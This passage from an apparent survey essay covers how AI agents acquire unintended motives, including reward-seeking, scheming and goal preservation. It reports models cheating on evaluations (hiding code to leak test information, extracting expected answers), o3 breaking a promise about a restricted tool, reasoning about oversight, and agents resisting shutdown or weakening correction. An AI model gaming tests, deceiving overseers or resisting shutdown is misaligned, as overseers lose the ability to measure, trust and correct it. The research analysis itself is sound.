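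In a further experiment, the agent learned to treat a means as an end. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. The patrol robot was also still drawn to its charger after the charger broke, but repeated failures to recharge would eventually have corrected that. This agent was no longer learning, so it would have kept collecting unneeded keys.

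The learning rule helps explain why this happens. In one standard method, the policy gradient, the agent changes the adjustable numbers θ in its policy after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient ∇ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return G determines how far to move in that direction. Reward therefore affects the size of the change but need not be an input to the policy. When the CoinRun agent reached the coin, the update strengthened whatever had made it run right. That would have included both a tendency to run right and a tendency to approach coins, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward can shape an agent in this way without becoming its aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief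 Updates* that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

More varied training is the best response to this problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. But they already knew that the coin's position was the problem. A designer who doesn't know which features will stop occurring together after training can't easily add training cases that separate them. Varied training also helped less in the maze, where the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

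Making an agent more skilled does not correct a flaw in its motivation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a biased model of the reward. A better model of the world would make the agent less clumsy, but also better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Which motives training favours

If several motives lead to the same behaviour in training, something else has to determine which one the agent ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* in 2025 to analyse this. They treat motives somewhat as biology treats traits, and use the model to work out which motives would lead to behaviour that gets those motives reinforced, and so would influence the AI once people use it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* restates the model and calls such motives *fit*.

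A simplified calculation shows how much a small grading error could affect an agent's motives. Suppose an agent could be motivated either to get a good score or to do the task well, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the first motive over the second by e^Δ, where Δ is the first motive's average reward minus the second's. If the *grader*, the process that scores the agent's work, makes no mistakes, both motives earn the same reward, so Δ is 0 and the odds don't change. If the grader instead gives 1 to a shortcut and 0 to honest work in 2% of tasks, Δ is 0.02, and after 300 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Seeking a good score could then start out a hundred times less likely than wanting to do the task well and end up four times as likely. Real training is more complicated because it adjusts many overlapping tendencies, not two complete motives.

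Three candidate motives would behave as follows:

| Motive | When the grader rewards the intended work | When the grader rewards a shortcut | When nobody grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Does the work | Takes the shortcut | Hard to predict |
| Pursuit of the intended task | Does the work | Does the work and loses reward | Does the work |
| Unrelated long-term goal | Does the work, so as to be kept | Takes the shortcut, so as to be kept | Pursues its own goal |

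Reward-seeking does well in training because it needs only one simple aim that applies everywhere, but it requires the agent to represent its grader. A language model that has read about AI training can do this, while the CoinRun agent almost certainly could not.

An agent that pursues the intended task does equally well in training as long as the grader is right, so designers can encourage this motivation by correcting the grader. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions openly permit the shortcut. Following instructions then no longer reduces the agent's reward, although Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

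An agent with an unrelated long-term goal could behave well in training because it expects to serve that goal better if its developers keep it and use it. Researchers call such an agent a *schemer*, and Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes it as the most frightening of the types he compares. Redwood Research gives one reason why schemers may be less likely than reward-seekers. A schemer has to keep the thought "I want a good score only to serve my real goal", but training never requires that thought, so it might fade and leave only the wish for a good score. This argument is speculative, because nobody knows how readily training removes reasoning that doesn't lower the score.

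Besides these three candidates, Redwood Research describes *kludges*, collections of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. Running right in CoinRun could be one element of a kludge. A single aim may not be much simpler than a large collection of habits, because an agent that wants only to score well still has to learn how to do so in every kind of task and may need most of the same habits. The model is useful for finding motives that would survive training, but predicting which will occur requires further assumptions about what is easy to learn.

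### Evidence from frontier models

The most capable language models now often depart from what their users intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on varied tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in the task specifications. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially increased how often they exploited these flaws.

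METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that such behaviour can make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one scores these attempts:

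| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust, but the gap between the lowest and the highest is still informative because they reflect different objectives. The model is estimated to manage about a day and a half of human work if the objective is to solve the tasks as METR intended, and over twenty times as much if it is to pass the tests. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap is not a fixed property of the model.

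Cheating alone does not reveal a motive, because a model could exploit tests out of narrow habit, without any concern for its score. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader favours a certain style of code and the developer favours the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* as the difference between the two copies in how often they use that style. The gap would be about 0 for a model that ignored both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader, and −100 for one that always followed the developer.

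The researchers applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from various points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
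| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so late in training it mostly followed the grader over its developer. The gap also tended to widen in tests of coding style, while gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

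This evidence counts against one of the three candidate motives, pure pursuit of the intended task, at least for the late o3 copy in these tests. It cannot distinguish reward-seeking from scheming, because a schemer would also do what the grader rewards. A researcher who studied o3's reasoning makes a similar point in a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. He thinks the correct interpretation of the model is "we can't tell what it is", although colleagues had often taken it for a simple reward-seeker.

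Later training may change the motive or merely hide it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI counted how often the same model, o3, reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the situation described to it. Such reasoning became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, even in one test where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In a test where the model could falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55% of samples in the late copy to 3% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. But such reasoning barely fell in an impossible programming task, from 62% to 58%, and it rose from 24% to 55% in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the large drop occurred because the model's motives improved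 or because it stopped writing its reasoning down.

Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool. We can infer little about motives from this, since a model motivated by a good score and one motivated to help would mostly behave the same way. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* concludes that researchers need evidence from inside models and from experiments in which possible motives predict different behaviour.

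### What changing motives ease and what they make worse

Motives that weaken as the agent satisfies them reduce the problem of choosing weights. Suppose inspection and exploration were needs of the patrol robot. If it spends a share x of its time on patrol, it is left with a deficit of 1 − x in inspection and x in exploration, and its drive is

$$D = w_1(1-x)^2 + w_2x^2$$

The drive is lowest when the robot spends a fraction x = w₁/(w₁ + w₂) of its time on patrol. With w₁ = 1, raising w₂ from 0.98 to 1.02 lowers that time from 50.5% to 49.5%. The same 4% change in the simple weighted sum ended patrols. The drive is less sensitive to the weights because of diminishing returns, so a fixed reward with a similar curve would have the same advantage. Neither approach helps with the parked cars, because the designer has to think of a need before giving it to the robot. To measure the benefit, researchers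 could retrain an agent with each weight a few per cent higher or lower and compare how it divides its time.

Tampering is probably a bigger problem when motives change, because a changing motive has to be stored somewhere, which gives the agent one more thing to alter. Metoyer's experiment suggests this but lacks an important control. Agents with a fixed reward should also have had an action that gave a reward of 0.64 once per episode. If their learning had collapsed too, the cause would be easily obtained reward in general, not changing needs. Another group could judge the reset by the needs they had before pressing it, which would test this reply to tampering in a learning agent.

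Curiosity and self-chosen goals could make misgeneralisation more or less likely. A curious agent encounters more varied situations, some of which may separate the intended goal from its proxies, as the randomly placed coins did. Curiosity would not have helped in the original CoinRun levels, though, because every coin was at the right-hand end. An agent that chooses its own goals also chooses much of its training experience. In the selection model, a motive could then become stronger by steering the agent into situations that reinforce it, even if another motive would have earned more reward elsewhere.

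If an agent's motives keep changing after training, test results also go out of date. A robot that goes for the coin in March may prefer the end of the level by June because of what it has learned since. Redwood Research expects something similar in AI systems that reflect on their aims, and suggests that changes could spread between copies through shared memory. Researchers could detect such drift by repeating, at intervals, a test that separates the intended goal from its likely proxies, with new examples each time and learning switched off during the test. For language models, they could measure the grader gap on fresh copies at the same intervals. They could also compare agents that keep learning with copies frozen at the start to measure how much of any change came from the agents' own experience.

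## Whether goals that change can be kept acceptable to people

Some agents' motives may drift after testing, but an older argument in AI safety is that capable agents will protect the goals they have, including bad ones.

### The case for fixed goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to terminal goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

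Suppose the patrol robot's terminal goal is to inspect gates. It expects to make 100 inspections next week, or 10 if an update makes it prefer exploring. After the update, it would not mind making 90 fewer inspections. But it has to decide whether to accept the update beforehand, while its goal is still to inspect gates, so it would count those 90 inspections as a loss.

The argument applies only to an agent that has a terminal goal about the future, can foresee how its later goals will affect its actions, and judges the result by its current goals. If the robot cared only about today's inspections, an update tonight would not affect them.

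Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others can trust it, become more compassionate because it already wants to, or drop part of a goal if that part takes more storage than it is likely to be worth. People often let their values change too. Someone who does not much like children may still decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

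*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer failing to pursue any goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but Bostrom's prediction that agents will tend to preserve their goals mostly still holds. Suppose a robot whose goal is to carry out inspections would complete 100 if it kept that goal and 10 if it accepted an update. If it compares updates as it compares other actions, it will prefer to keep the goal, because it still has the goal when it makes the comparison.

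*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. One contributor thinks that real learning systems have something closer to a distribution over many possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and keeps evolving. The contributor expects such systems to be morally uncertain by default, but doubts that people could persuade a much more intelligent system. This view assumes that training produces such a mixture and that the system does not later consolidate it into one goal. Bostrom's argument does not rule this out, because it starts from an agent that already has a terminal goal.

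### What shifting needs change

In a homeostatic agent, needs come and go under a fixed rule and the agent has no reason to preserve them, so Bostrom's argument applies to the set points instead. A robot whose set point is a full battery, and which plans using its present drive, would treat a new set point of half charge as a permanent deficit, so it has a reason to keep the old one.

A harder case is an agent that, unlike the patrol robot with a changing motivation state, plans ahead according to its current motive. Suppose the agent's motive alternates between exploring and inspecting every ten steps. While its motive is exploring, the agent assigns a value of 1 to each future step of exploring, and it can lock its current motive in place.

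| Discount rate γ | Motives keep alternating | Present motive locked | Gain from locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.41 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2 | 0.1% |

With γ at 0.9, the agent has a substantial reason to lock in exploring now, and ten steps later it would have the same reason to lock in inspecting. Shifting motives therefore do not remove the incentive to protect goals. They can make the agent work against its own later motives, unless it plans only a few steps ahead.

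### Goals that grow out of conflict

One proposal for making changeable goals safe is modeled on child development. An infant wants both to be near a caregiver and to explore. Neither want stays satisfied for long, and each grows while the infant satisfies the other, so the infant could alternate between them forever. It avoids this by finding something that partly satisfies both. A smile from across the room comes to stand in for being held, so the infant can explore while checking for the smile. Seeking the smile then becomes a goal in itself, and later conflicts produce more abstract goals, such as good grades or social acceptance.

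An artificial agent could start with similarly concrete needs and build its own goals from them. Because the needs keep returning, such an agent should be unlikely to pursue one goal and ignore everything else, and people would have time to step in if it began to. If it started with a need for human approval, its later goals should stay responsive to people. Many agents with different goals could also limit one another, as people do.

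The evidence for this comes from research on children, and it applies to machines only by analogy. In the model, development is chaotic, so even a careful upbringing could produce different results each time, and people would have to test every agent separately. Substitution is also a weak point, because if a smile can replace being held, a recording of a smile might replace the person. Needs for food and rest limit human obsessions partly because nothing can replace food or rest.

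### A drive inside a boundary

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes separating an agent's drive from its reasoning. The drive, or "id", decides whether the agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, and keeps adapting from one task to the next. A language model, the "ego", works out how to carry out that decision. A boundary that the id cannot alter surrounds both. It determines which observations the system trusts, which consequences may reshape the drive, and what the agent may do. It also contains hard constraints that the agent may not trade away, however much it adapts.

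Shkolnikov tested only the idea that a useful drive can arise without reasoning or an assigned task. In a simulated dish, a controller with twenty adjustable numbers steered a body that a crude guidance signal was already pushing towards food. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or could observe its remaining lifetime. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages for 100 lifetimes, three times per condition. The table gives the share of time spent near food in the three runs.

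| | Populations that kept adapting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance out of date | 68%, 74%, 86% | 40.5% for the best constant push without sensing |
| Left and right reversed in the food sensor | Above 40.5% in every run | Below 1% for frozen populations |
| Food moved to another source | 80%, 54%, 72% | 43%, 17%, 20% for frozen populations |

In an earlier version with better guidance, selection produced a constant backward push instead of steering. The push parked the body just inside the food zone, although a hand-built controller that used the sensors did better.

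Shkolnikov lists nine risks of persistent agents and counts two as demonstrated: unintended strategies, and behaviour that changes during operation. The experiment implies a third, that an agent could abandon a constraint when breaking it helps the agent persist. The other six, including incomplete shutdown, remain untested, as does the boundary. The backward push is a reason for caution about the boundary, because a process that finds unplanned routes to food could also find unplanned ways past a boundary. A real boundary would also have to withstand a capable language model rather than the experiment's twenty numbers.

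### Needs that people can inspect

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a conversational agent with needs suited to dialogue, such as competence, reducing uncertainty, care for the user, and legitimacy, which covers ethics and safety. The agent tries to keep each need within a target range instead of maximising it. The needs are explicit variables, and the agent chooses a type of action, such as clarifying or staying silent, before it writes any text, so people could trace a reply to the state that led to it. For example, if a student is distressed, the need to provide care rises, and the agent chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing.

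The overall score of an action a is

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i\Big(\prod_j C_{ij}\Big)^{1/p_i}\prod_k(1 - D_{ik})$$

For each goal i, the formula averages the p considerations in favour, C, and multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks with each objection, D. It then adds up the goals' scores, each weighted by w. Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives strong objections "veto-like force", but as written, an objection cancels only the contribution of the goal it belongs to. Suppose there are eight goals, each with a weight of 1. An action that scores 0.9 on seven goals and zero on the eighth, because of a total objection on legitimacy, gets 6.3. It therefore ranks above a harmless action that scores 0.7 on all eight and gets 5.6. To create a real veto, the designer would have to enter the objection under every goal.

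For stability, the architecture relies on a framework called MetaMo. It requires that one update F of the agent's state bring any two states x and y closer together, up to a small allowance ε:

$$d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y) + \varepsilon,\quad c<1$$

With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, two copies with the same experiences would end up no more than 1 apart, however different they were at the start. The copies could still converge on something people dislike. This limit would also stop agents from keeping very different interests once their experiences became the same.

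A separate "governor" moves the agent only a fraction α of the way from its present state to the proposed new one. This slows the agent's drift but does not limit its total distance. If the proposed state is always one unit ahead and α is 0.05, the agent moves 50 units in 1,000 updates.

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their work as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, and they have not finished connecting the scoring rule to the stability condition. They also warn that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while optimising something hidden. They propose keeping records of states and actions open to audit, but this helps only if the visible needs control what the agent does.

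### Robots that choose their own subgoals

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from robots that keep learning and set their own subgoals. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible, because people disagree about who should choose the values and which to choose, values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them in full. People should therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this, but does not fully determine how.

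They answer that the risk must be limited, justified and open to reassessment. Playground builders can't prevent every fall, but they can make sure that no child falls far or onto concrete. Whether a risk is justified also depends on who bears it and whether they had a say. A catastrophic or irreversible harm is not acceptable just because it is unlikely.

The proposed process has four stages. First, developers make the robot's abilities reliable and make its appearance reflect them accurately. Experts then decide where it may work. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually and establishes an "envelope" of permissible learned behaviours. Private users may have it only after that. People need not predict its every action, just as they need not predict a dog's, but they should know roughly what it can and cannot do.

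van Lier and colleagues argue for this framework but do not test it in a trial. The main technical difficulty is recognising which behaviours fall outside the envelope, because a robot that keeps learning at home will produce behaviours that never appeared in the hospital. They set aside robots that choose their own terminal goals, which they regard as a remote possibility, so their proposal applies to subgoals that serve an assigned task or the general assignment to learn as much as possible.

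### Stopping an agent that persists

A similar argument to Bostrom's about goals applies to survival. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not value its own existence.

Shkolnikov points out that persistence can also reside in a much simpler component, which gets its power from the models and tools around it. A small calculation shows how selection could produce shutdown avoidance, though his experiments did not show it. Suppose two kinds of controller are equally good, but one keeps wandering within reach of an off switch and loses 1% of its copies per generation. After 500 generations, the ratio of the other kind to this one has grown about 150-fold. This can happen without either kind representing the switch or wanting to survive.

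The effect disappears if stopping a controller does not affect which controllers leave copies, for example because the operator later restores every stopped controller with its remaining lifetime intact. This is a useful design rule for pauses, but it cannot apply to permanent shutdown. Shkolnikov would also keep credentials, copying and access to resources under outside control, since stopping one copy does not stop the others.

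In other designs, whether an agent resists shutdown or correction can depend on details that are easy to overlook. A homeostatic agent minimises its future deficits. Being switched off is therefore the best possible outcome if the formula stops counting deficits at that point, but one of the worst if it counts an unpowered agent as permanently short of energy. In MetaMo, a single overarching goal called individuation covers both respect for safety limits and self-preservation, so strengthening it to make the agent more cautious might also make the agent more resistant to shutdown. Individuation also slows the governor. When individuation is at its maximum and the opposing goal, growth, is at zero, α is 0 and the motivational state can no longer change, even in response to a correction.

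### When the loop settles in the wrong place

An agent that accepts every shutdown could still drift towards motives nobody wanted. Suppose a household robot learns that spare parts are useful and starts to collect them for their own sake. Let w be the share of its motivation that goes to collecting, which its owners would like to be 0. Before each activity, the robot draws a motive three times, with probability w of drawing "collect", and follows the majority. It then spends a share 3w² − 2w³ of its time collecting. If practice strengthens the motive behind it, w moves towards that share, while the owners' corrections pull it back with strength c:

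$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (3w^2 - 2w^3 - w) - c\,w = w(1-w)(2w-1) - c\,w$$

No collecting is always an attractor. Weak correction leaves a second one, with a tipping point between them:

| Correction c | Tipping point | Unwanted attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| More than 0.125 | None | None |

At c = 0.10, a robot that starts at w = 0.60 recovers, but one that starts at 0.65 ends up devoting most of its motivation to collecting. If owners raised the correction from 0 to 0.12, an established habit would weaken only from 1.00 to 0.80. They might then give up, although slightly more correction would eliminate the habit. Drift is also easy to miss early on because it starts slowly. Without correction, w takes about 4.6 time units to rise from 0.51 to 0.60, but only 3.8 more to reach 0.90.

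Suppose instead that the robot can weaken the correction by attending less to its owners as collecting takes over, so that the correction is c(1 − w). The unwanted attractor then stays at w = 1 until c reaches 1, eight times the previous threshold. The exact numbers depend on this simple model, but the higher threshold illustrates why Shkolnikov wants constraints outside the part that adapts. His boundary would still mainly restrict the robot's actions, so a robot could stay at w = 1, blocked from collecting but trying again whenever it found an opening.

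In the developmental proposal, returning needs would correct the agent's goals, but the agent's search for substitutes could weaken those needs. MetaMo's condition would rule out two distant attractors if Mikeda and Goertzel could show that their agent satisfies it. The reassessments that van Lier and colleagues require would help if they were frequent enough to catch the slow early drift.

### Managing instrumental goals

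In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that people should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them. He draws on Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, in which an end requires certain things, as a house requires bricks and beams. If training rewards long-term planning and an AI system operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for its assigned end, although no designer asked for it. Other instrumental behaviours arise by accident, when a user's request and one of the system's abilities combine in a way nobody foresaw. Neither kind is a bug that a programmer can remove. Fourie recommends shaping the system's ends and surroundings, limiting its possible actions and, in the short term, shortening its planning horizon.

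The argument is philosophical, and "necessity" may be too strong, since an end often allows several means and designers can block some of them. Shorter horizons should still discourage planned self-protection, as illustrated by the drop from 35% to 0.1% in the gain from locking a motive. They would not help with selection, which favoured the controllers that stayed away from the switch without any planning. They would also defeat the purpose of an agent like Shkolnikov's, which is meant to carry its drive from one task to the next. Fourie assumes that people impose an AI system's ends from outside, so his account applies less to goals that an agent has come to pursue for their own sake.

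Resistance to being stopped also seems different from other instrumental goals. An agent that gathers too many resources is manageable as long as people can pause it, take away some of its resources and change its limits. If the agent can prevent this, other forms of management fail too, and the risk no longer meets the requirement that people can revise their judgement and act on it. Designers therefore have good reason to try to eliminate this one goal, even if they can't guarantee success.

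### Measurements over months and years

Researchers could investigate the dispute over fixed goals by telling a trained agent that it will be changed and letting it give up some reward to prevent the change. Some changes would only end a current need early, and others would alter the set points. If Bostrom's argument is right, agents will give up reward mainly to protect the set points, and will give up more the further ahead they plan. If agents have a shifting distribution of goals instead, what they protect should depend heavily on the situation in which they are offered the choice.

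To look for unwanted attractors, researchers could start many copies of an agent with slightly different motives and give them the same experiences for months. If the copies converge, researchers can estimate c in MetaMo's condition from how fast they do so. If the copies separate into groups, there is a tipping point between their starting motives. Researchers could then correct the worst group until it recovers, withdraw the correction and see whether the old motive returns.

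Researchers could study shutdown in Shkolnikov's dish with few resources. They could put an off switch near the food and compare populations where the switch ends a controller's lineage with those where it only pauses the controller. They could also add a forbidden zone where controllers live longer, and test whether a constraint outside the controllers holds for thousands of lifetimes. Each condition would need more than three runs, because the existing runs varied so much.

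To be 95% confident that robots among people have serious incidents less than once in 10,000 robot-days, testers need to observe about 30,000 robot-days without one, such as 100 robots for 300 days. That calculation assumes that the risk is the same every day. If the robots' goals keep changing, 300 days without an incident are weak evidence about their third year. A small group of robots could therefore run a year or more ahead of the rest under close observation, so that people see how their goals change before thousands of others reach the same age.
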